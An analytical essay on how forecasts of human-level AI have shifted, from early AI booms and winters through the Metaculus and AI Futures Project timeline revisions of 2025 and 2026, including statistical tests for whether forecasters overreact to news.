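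Although the faster trend turned out to be more accurate, forecasting halfway between the two trends was reasonable at the time. In March 2025 the faster trend was about 11 months old, so by Lindy's law it had only a 34 percent chance of lasting until the end of 2026.

Extrapolating a recent trend can also get the direction of change wrong. Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems forecast real events against its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the best AI team's average score relative to the professionals, with zero meaning that the two did equally well.

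| Contest | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A straight line fitted to the first four scores would have shown AI falling further behind. Instead, the gap had almost closed by 2026, and the summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant.

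People's judgements of when AI would match the best human forecasters also differed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Superforecasters were then still ahead on FRI's test, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026, less than a year later, FRI announced that AI had probably drawn level on that test. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, and in 2025 he wrote that such systems couldn't compete with the best people. Cowen's forecast looks much closer than Silver's. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, and that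 projection is still unresolved.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over to distant dates?

The AI Digest survey suggests that good short-range forecasting records can't yet tell us whose dates for AGI to adopt. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. FRI likewise found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on its 38 questions and their estimates of the risks that AI and other threats pose by 2100.

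People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over whether benchmarks track progress towards AGI, and accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that question.

Errors in the growth rate also matter more for distant dates. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days instead of every 207, a difference of three years over ten doublings. The *AI 2027* forecasters had a related problem when they converted their grade for 2025 into dates. At 65 percent of the original pace, their scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power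 and staff, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both estimates used the same grade and differed only in their assumptions about later years.

Long-range forecasts that have already failed are a biased sample. If a researcher predicted in 2024 that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2054, a solution by 2026 could show that the date was far too late, but nobody could show that it was too early until 2054. Checking every milestone on a list after a fixed period is a better test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this for a survey in which 352 AI experts had predicted dates for 32 milestones. Six years after the survey, it judged their forecasts "just right" overall. This is encouraging for forecasts a few years ahead, though most of the milestones were specific tasks much narrower than AGI.

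FRI's next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

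## Did past forecasts follow booms and winters?

Most recent forecasts underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, but the best-known forecasts from the field's first decades greatly overestimated it. A common explanation is that forecasters are influenced by the mood around them, so they expect human-level AI soon during a boom and much later during an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and expectations. If this is right, people reading forecasts made during a boom should expect human-level AI to arrive later than predicted.

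A fair test needs a measure of booms and winters that doesn't depend on the forecasts, such as research funding or conference attendance. Otherwise, people can call a period a boom because its forecasts were bold. The test should also compare the number of years until the forecast date, rather than the date itself. Someone who predicts 2040 for twenty years shortens that wait by twenty years without becoming more optimistic.

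The hypothesis is that the average predicted wait is shorter in booms than in winters. A single shift from short waits to long ones can't confirm it, because people who start out too hopeful and learn from failure would show the same shift. If mood is the cause, the waits should shorten again in the next boom. Even that might be a response to real advances, since booms often follow them, and this makes the swings of 2025 and 2026 hard to interpret.

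### The first boom

In a 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He puts the peak of optimism between the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, and about 1973. Some of the field's founders believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intellect. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

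The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts are unusually easy to track because he kept giving dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5 (13 to 30 years). In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 he thought a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in 1994, give or take ten years.

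Between 1962 and 1970, Good's forecast date moved 16 years later, so the wait he expected grew from 16 years to 24. According to Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By April 1972, McCarthy thought it might take five hundred years or only five. Both men became more cautious during the boom, before the funding cuts of 1973, so they were probably responding to how hard the problem had turned out to be.

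The period's most quoted forecast may not be genuine. In a 1970 article for Life magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said the quotation was made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misnamed Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor, could travel about the Moon for months.

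Minsky may still have said it. Muehlhauser did not have the rebuttal, and Minsky's account of what he had believed in 1970 comes from decades later. A safer source for his views is a 1967 book in which he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That is still very optimistic, but it implies a wait of perhaps 25 or 30 years instead of less than ten.

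Muehlhauser thinks people also exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. This defence is weak because comparative advantage determines who does a job when people and machines could both do it, so Simon could expect machines to be capable of everything and still expect people to have work. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by a historian of computing in Communications of the ACM, quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years".

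Some researchers in the early 1960s were less optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky pressed John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Neither Shannon nor Pierce named a year, so a collection of dated forecasts leaves out their views and makes the period look more optimistic than it was.

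### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report that the British government used to justify ending support for AI at all but two universities. In the United States, Congress barred the defence research agency ARPA (soon renamed DARPA) from funding research with no direct military use. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts still discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

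That seems to fit the hypothesis, but whether it does depends on how one measures booms and winters. Communications of the ACM reports that SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew by about 19 percent a year before the supposed winter and about 23 percent a year during it. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and books mentioned artificial intelligence more and more often throughout the decade.

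Researchers became cautious while membership was growing but funding was being cut, so this episode fits the hypothesis only if funding is the better measure of the field's climate. Funding may be the better measure, because the cuts hit a few famous laboratories hardest, and the people most likely to make public forecasts worked there. But those people had also made the forecasts that were failing, so nobody can tell from this one episode whether they grew cautious because they had less money or because they had been wrong.

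### The expert-systems boom

The 1980s are a better test, because money and attention clearly returned. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One such system configured orders for the computer maker DEC and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. If forecasts follow booms, researchers should have started predicting human-level AI again.

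Past forecasts hardly followed booms and winters. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement during the 1980s boom was mostly about useful narrow programs. The main collection of published forecasts has only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were trying to temper the excitement. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, held near the height of the boom, at which Drew McDermott of Yale warned that excessive expectations could end in disaster.

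Moravec's dates contradict the hypothesis. His expected wait grew from about ten years in 1974, at the start of the supposed first winter, to about 35 to 45 years in the mid-1980s, during a boom. He is only one person, and most of the change came from assuming a cheaper machine, but few other people gave dates in both periods.

The bust McDermott feared did come. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, dates the real AI winter from the late 1980s and describes it as a two-decade slump. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Yet public forecasts of human-level AI became common again during this slump, made by a group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Kurzweil's and Moravec's best-known forecasts also date from these years.

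### The 1972 survey

A survey is a better guide to what a field believes than individual forecasts are, because individual forecasters choose whether to speak. The only survey from these decades polled British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had been a target of Lighthill's report, published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Of the respondents, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding).

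AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* gives 67 respondents, while Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives 63, possibly because a few people skipped this question. AI Impacts also writes that almost all respondents expected a wait of more than twenty years, which doesn't fit the 27 percent figure. The two claims are nearly compatible if most of that 27 percent chose the option of exactly twenty years.

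Grace takes the median wait to be 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years in most later surveys. The respondents seem to have had only five options, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up. If the expectations of the 32 percent who chose 50 years were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would have been about 42 years. Either way, respondents in 1972 were no more optimistic than those of the 2000s and early 2010s.

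This is evidence against the hypothesis if 1972 belongs to the boom, as its place in Muehlhauser's chronology suggests. But some historians date the start of the disappointment to 1966, when a scientific committee's report led the American government to stop funding machine translation. On that view, the respondents had already had six years to become more cautious. The survey still shows that caution was common before the cuts of 1973. It also shows that the famous optimists Simon, Minsky and Good, who had all predicted much shorter waits in the preceding years, were unrepresentative.

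### Sixty-five public predictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned a search for published predictions of human-level AI, which found 95 that implied a date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes an edited version of 65 that leaves out duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. For each prediction, the researchers recorded the earliest date by which the speaker implied that human-level AI would more likely than not exist.

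The correlation between the date of a prediction and the length of the wait it predicted is 0.13, so the date accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in waits. Predictions from before and after 2000 also look alike. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differs by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance.

Neither result tests the hypothesis well, because a correlation with time detects a steady drift, whereas moods go up and down. Suppose five equally long periods alternated between boom and winter, with predicted waits of 20, 40, 20, 40 and 20 years. The waits would follow the mood perfectly, but their correlation with time would be zero.

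Splitting the data at 2000 has a similar problem, because both halves include booms and winters. The earlier half covers the first boom, the expert-systems boom and a decade of winter, while the later half covers the rest of that winter and the start of a new boom. According to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019), attendance at six of the largest AI conferences grew by 21 percent a year from 2011 to 2018.

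The best support for the hypothesis comes from the six predictions made before 1980, all of which gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each prediction had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 percent. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the six as independent. By Muehlhauser's count, five of the set's predictions come from the earliest AI scientists, who knew and influenced one another. And because the six come from a single period, we can't tell from them whether the short waits reflect the mood of the time or inexperience.

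Who makes the predictions also changes from one period to the next. The table gives the median date for each group.

| Group | Predictions before 2000 | Predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | None | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 1988 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 2030 |
| Others | 2036 | 2101 |

Since 2000, AGI researchers have predicted dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers. If a boom draws more AGI researchers into public debate, the average predicted wait falls even if nobody changes their mind. Forecasters in the first boom were mainly AI researchers, while those in the 1990s were mainly futurists, so comparing the two periods largely means comparing two groups of people. Some of the samples are also tiny. The 1988 date, for example, comes from seven people, most of whom wrote very early.

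### Is AI always twenty years away?

A rival hypothesis is that people always predict human-level AI about twenty years ahead, which is near enough to make their work seem relevant but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this on the original 95 predictions and reported in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) that predicted waits of 15 to 25 years were the most common. In their charts, 21 of 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones fell 16 to 25 years ahead.

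Those are 34 and 39 percent, so most people did not say twenty years. Some of the cluster may also come from how Armstrong converted statements into dates. He used the midpoint when someone gave a range, so "within 40 years" could become 20 years. AI Impacts objects that this method might place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the two speakers probably mean much the same thing.

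Forecasters can reason well and still keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, will always give a median of twenty years. They should change that forecast only if they learn something about the yearly chance. But forecasters who had watched several decades of AI research should have learned something about it, so a wait that never changed would still be suspicious.

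Armstrong and Sotala's more striking claim, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" were almost certainly the entries labelled "expert authority" in a column about how each person had reached a prediction. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Darrach, the Life journalist, therefore counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

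Armstrong then regrouped the edited data by profession. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 percent of their predictions, futurists in 47 percent, other AI researchers in 27 percent and everyone else in 13 percent. The groups clearly differ, although the samples are small. The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years, if it exists, seems mainly limited to people who work on AGI or write about the future.

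The paper also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because predictions of a short wait for AI have had more time to fail than predictions of a long one. The failed set should therefore have a larger share of short waits, so if the two sets look alike, recent forecasters must be predicting fewer long waits than earlier ones did.

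### Do people expect AI just before they die?

The Maes–Garreau law, a more personal version of the idea that hope drives forecasts, holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. The dates reportedly matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine stated this as a law in 2007, but nobody had kept Maes's data.

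Predictions of human-level AI don't follow the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictors gave a date within five years of their expected death. If the law held, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about thirty years longer than a 60-year-old, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. In the edited data, the correlation is −0.017.

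AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for mind uploading, which would save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would. The failed test is therefore evidence against one kind of wishful thinking. It has little bearing on whether forecasts followed booms and winters, because a whole field can become excited without its members' ages influencing the dates they predict.

### What the gaps hide

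Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey of AI timelines between 1972 and 2005, a period that includes the disputed winter of the 1970s, the whole expert-systems boom and most of the slump that followed. Surveys from those years would have been the most useful for checking whether researchers' forecasts changed with booms and winters.

Public statements are a poor substitute for surveys. AI Impacts compared surveys with statements by similar kinds of people and found that the statements gave dates about a decade earlier. The gap varied. One survey of AGI researchers had a median two years earlier than comparable statements, while a survey of a more general group had a median 23 years later. People with surprising views have more reason to publish them. Anyone who compares statements from a boom with a survey from a winter will therefore find a difference of about ten years even if opinion never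 changed.

When some researchers don't give forecasts, the average of the published ones can be too early or too late. If half of all researchers expect human-level AI in 20 years and half in 60, the average forecast is 40 years when everyone gives a date. If optimists keep quiet during a winter to avoid ridicule, the average rises to 60. If pessimists keep quiet instead because the subject seems too remote to discuss, the average falls to 20, as one might expect in a boom. The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 all came from people who had a method for getting a date, and there is no way to know what researchers who gave no date would have said.

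The published forecasts also come from a narrow group. Of the 65 in the edited set, Muehlhauser attributes 18 to the futurists of the 1990s and 23 to interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. MIRI, which commissioned the search, was co-founded by one of those futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and had created the website where Kruel published most of his interviews. Researchers with other contacts might have found a quite different set.

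Even an unbiased set of this size would probably be too small to detect a moderate effect. Suppose predicted waits have a standard deviation of 20 years and booms shorten them by 10 years. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 63 forecasts from booms and 63 from winters. In Armstrong's regrouping, 22 percent of the predictions lie more than 75 years ahead, so the actual spread is wider and a researcher would need even more forecasts.

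Nobody seems to have published a newer analysis that sorts forecasts by boom and winter. Regular surveys since 2016 should eventually make such an analysis easier, but so far they all fall within the same boom.

### Should forecasters discount dates given in a boom?

Muehlhauser began his study because he had encountered the argument that AI has been hyped repeatedly, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Little evidence supports the claim of repeated hype about human-level AI. A few prominent researchers were much too optimistic about it during the first boom. Researchers in the second boom promised too much for expert systems but mostly avoided predicting human-level AI. One clear case is a reason to be careful with confident forecasts from a young field, but it isn't enough to work out how many years to add to a date forecast today.

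The evidence supports widening a forecast more strongly than moving it later. Armstrong and Sotala recommended dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline, and their spreadsheet error doesn't undermine that advice. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart, a far larger difference than any effect of booms and winters that the data can show.

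## Did the swings of 2025 and 2026 follow evidence or mood?

Forecasts from earlier decades are too few to show whether people's dates followed AI booms and winters. The records since 2025 are much better because several forecasters have published dates for the same milestones every few months, often with reasons. Their dates have moved earlier, then later, then earlier again.

### How far did the dates move?

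Metaculus's question about the first general AI system has the longest series. Its median was November 2031 when 1,421 people had answered. By February 2025, after 78 more answers and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, the median had moved to April 2030. The January 2026 figure below comes from Rob Wiblin's 80,000 Hours Podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026).

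| Time of forecast | Median | Implied wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 years | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 6.9 years | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 years | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years | Wiblin |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years | Metaculus |

The median moved 43 months later in about a year, then 14 months earlier in two months. The median for the easier milestone in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) also moved later, from December 2026 (as of December 2024) to May 2027 (as of July 2025).

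Some of the lengthening would have happened even if no forecaster had changed their mind. Suppose that in February 2025 forecasters gave general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2026. Once 2025 ended without it, the 55th percentile of their old forecast would become the new median, a year or so later than the old one. That leaves well over two years of the lengthening unexplained.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters give reasons for most of their changes. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about 18 months that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

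| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results of the *AI 2027* model, high RE-Bench scores |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: the finished model |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a talk with Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, signs that AI tools slowed programmers |
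| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results of the AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | None for the small changes since November |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

Kokotajlo moved later in February 2025, when Metaculus was near its earliest date, so he wasn't simply following the crowd. For the Automated Coder, his median went from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030. These changes are small compared with Lifland's uncertainty. In August, he put a 10 percent chance on a date before June 2027 and 10 percent on one after October 2070, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

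Some forecasts hardly moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, through the release of GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. A small market on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, copies the Metaculus question. Its expected date was early 2036 in April 2025, and over the next year it moved only four months later. The market has just 23 traders, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion. In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the median for HLMI moved only five years, from 2047 in 2023 to 2042 in a later survey.

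### Wiblin's two explanations

In January 2026 Wiblin gave mostly technical reasons why timelines had lengthened. People had hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also make them better at messier work, such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. He thought that over two thirds of the reasoning models' gains came from letting them think for longer, which companies could not keep scaling up without far more chips. He also pointed to the gap between impressive demonstrations and modest effects in workplaces. He wasn't confident in this explanation, since companies had always found something new to scale up.

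In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026) calls his earlier episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published, because opinion had turned by the time it came out. He traces the reversal to Claude Opus 4.5, which convinced many programmers in December 2025 that they could leave an AI agent alone with a substantial task. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October and was praising them two months later.

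Wiblin shortened his own timelines by about a year. He cites useful agents arriving earlier than he expected, fast revenue growth, Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research, Claude Mythos's jump in scores, and long reasoning costing less than he had feared. The main evidence against shortening them was that AI still did badly at messy work. For example, the bank balance of a Stockholm café run by an AI manager had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

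He measures the 2025 lengthening from a Metaculus median of July 2031, but the median's low point was April 2030, so he understates the swing by more than a year. The timing also limits one of his explanations. The Metaculus median had already moved 27 months later by August 2025, out of an eventual 43, but Toby Ord's essays on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning and the rising cost of agents came out in October and December. Ord's arguments may have kept forecast dates late, but those essays can't have caused most of the move. Disappointment that reasoning training had helped only in narrow areas could have begun earlier.

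Wiblin has since withdrawn much of the argument about thinking time. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that agents still cost around 3 percent of what a person would for the same tasks. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger tasks. Wiblin notes that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but it removes one of the more specific reasons for the pessimism of late 2025.

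Later evidence also weakened his July interpretation of Mythos. Progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had jumped with Mythos and then seemed to return to its old rate, so he concluded that a larger model had caused a one-off gain, though he warned that this rested on two data points two months apart. METR's November assessment of Anthropic instead pointed to a faster pace since October 2025.

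The strongest evidence for mood in his account is that Epoch's public index began rising faster in 2024 and kept roughly that pace through both the gloom and the excitement that followed. GPT-5 was on trend, yet much of the public considered it a failure. Someone forecasting from the index alone would have had a reason to shorten their timeline once, but little reason to lengthen it in 2025 and shorten it again in 2026. However, the index doesn't measure how useful agents are at work, so forecasters who responded to that weren't necessarily following mood.

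### How can mood be told apart from learning?

A rational forecaster can change their mind but can't predict in which direction. If they give AGI a 30 percent chance by some date, and expect next month's news to raise that to 40 percent on average, they should already be at 40. Their forecast can still move a lot in both directions as news arrives, so reversals alone don't show that a forecaster made a mistake.

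Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a test. If p is the probability of an event, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero when the answer is known. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. For a single change from p to q,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q).

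A rational forecaster's next probability q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p) at the starting probability.

Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 30 percent to 50, back to 30, and then to 55. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.0625, for a total movement of 0.14. Uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.21 to 0.25. This much movement without a fall in uncertainty looks like overreaction.

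Excess movement doesn't prove overreaction, because the equality holds only on average over all possible outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses to see whether both land heads. The chance starts at 25 percent, rises to 50 percent if the first toss is heads, and falls to zero if the second is tails. Movement on that path is 0.31, above the expected 0.19, though the observer has made no mistake. If the first toss is tails, movement is only 0.06.

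A single forecaster's series of forecasts is strong evidence of irrational updating only if its movement is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that a rational forecaster who starts at 30 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of total movement above about 2.5. A forecaster switching between 30 and 50 percent would have to switch about 62 times to reach that limit. Augenblick and Rabin think the true limit is lower, perhaps by half, but nobody's published AGI forecasts come close even to that.

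With many paths, a researcher can test whether average movement exceeds the average fall in uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest that total movement in the sample should be at least 3, which would take about 21 paths like the invented one. The paths also need to be largely independent. Hundreds of people's AGI forecasts based on the same news provide much less evidence than the same number of forecasts on unrelated questions.

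Published median dates aren't enough for the test either, so a researcher would need the probability of AGI by a fixed date, recorded with each forecast. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster if nothing limits how uncertain the forecaster was, and median dates have the same problem.

Rough interpolation between Metaculus's quartiles gives about a 52 percent chance of general AI by the end of 2030 in February 2025, 42 percent in August and 37 percent in October. Over those eight months, movement was about 0.013 and uncertainty fell by about 0.017, so the lengthening of timelines shows no sign of excess movement. The median shifted by more than three years, but this probability fell by only 15 points. The reversal in early 2026 would add movement and restore some uncertainty, but the total would still be far below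 3.

Forecasters in general probably revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Those who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second. The participants' pay didn't depend on accuracy, so people with more at stake might do better.

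Forecasters may overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If it applies to AI, forecast dates would move too far after each model release or viral essay and too little after something important happened. Later corrections would look like new swings. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi writes of November 2026 that many updates "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously".

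### How does refitting move a date?

A forecaster's dates can swing without any change in mood, simply because the same rule is applied to new data. A milestone seven doublings away would take 49 months to reach at METR's older doubling time of seven months, but 28 months at the newer one of four months. Refitting the trend to recent models therefore brings the date forward by 21 months, even if every model released since the last forecast was close to what some forecasters expected.

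Errors in the newest scores have a large effect on a short trend. Suppose the horizon really doubles every 5.5 months, and a forecaster fits a year of data in which the last model's score is 50 percent too high. The horizon then appears to double every 4.3 months, and the forecast date for a milestone twelve doublings away moves forward by more than a year. An error this large is well within METR's usual margin, and a more accurate score for the next model would push the date back.

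In the April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited METR's new set of tasks, results for three newer models, and their own further analysis. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

One way to compare the two changes is with a simple exponential that starts from an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. A horizon of three working years is then about twelve doublings away, so the shorter doubling time brings it forward by roughly 18 months. Lowering the threshold to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. The AI Futures Model is more complicated, and his median moved by only about a year and a half in all, but most of that change probably came from the shorter doubling time.

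Changing the threshold deserves more suspicion than changing the slope. Opus 4.6 had already raised the latest measured horizon and steepened the fitted trend, so lowering the threshold as well counts one impressive model a third time. This could be justified if the model did more useful work than its horizon suggested, but Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the size of the cut by judgement rather than deriving it from data.

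Wiblin treated the same METR data differently. He already expected horizons to double every four months, so he saw no reason to change his timeline when they kept growing. Both responses make sense, because forecasters should change their views only to the extent that the evidence differs from what they expected.

Extrapolating revenue from a few months of growth can give absurd results. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, after five and a half months of growth at a pace that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. At that pace, it would equal the output of the world economy in early 2028. At the company's longer-run rate of tenfold a year, it would reach that level in late 2029. Neither will happen, and Wiblin doesn't suggest otherwise, but changing how many months the forecaster includes moves the date by more than a year and a half.

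### Why do forecasters move together?

Public forecasters read the same papers and try the same models, so real news should move them in the same direction, but a shared source can also spread a mistake. Wiblin thinks the huge audience for *AI 2027* affected the mood, and it may have. But the scenario can't have caused the early dates, because it came out in April 2025, two months after Metaculus's forecast had reached April 2030. Its popularity also wasn't enough to keep the dates early, since Metaculus's forecast then moved later.

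The group of forecasters also changed. Between February and August 2025, the number of people who had answered the Metaculus question rose from 1,499 to 1,741. If every newcomer had chosen a date later than the new median and nobody else had changed their forecast, the median could have moved by about two years. This case is extreme, but it shows that a crowd's median can move a long way without many people changing their minds.

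The influence of other people on these forecasts is unusually well documented because the forecasters admit to it. Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and later recalled that he did so at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because he thought the field attracted those who expected AGI soon. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after his talk with Greenblatt. In April 2026 he and his colleagues gave some weight to the views of company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner than they did.

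Deferring to well-informed people is often sensible, since they may know something the forecaster doesn't, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. If two forecasters shorten their timelines after reading the same METR chart, and then each shortens them again because the other did, the second change isn't based on any new evidence.

Commercial interest is a poor explanation of the swings. Early in 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all described AGI or something like it as a few years away at most, and companies that need investors gain from such claims. But the companies had the same interest in late 2025, when outside forecasts moved later. Commercial interest could make forecasts consistently too early, but it would explain the changes in direction only if its influence had weakened and then recovered.

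Some apparent changes in forecasts come from comparing different things. In early 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his prediction back by years. According to the AI Futures Project, the newspapers compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a median, or with the new model's output at its middle settings. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the website had calculated from Lifland's settings. His own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a real change, but smaller than readers would have inferred.

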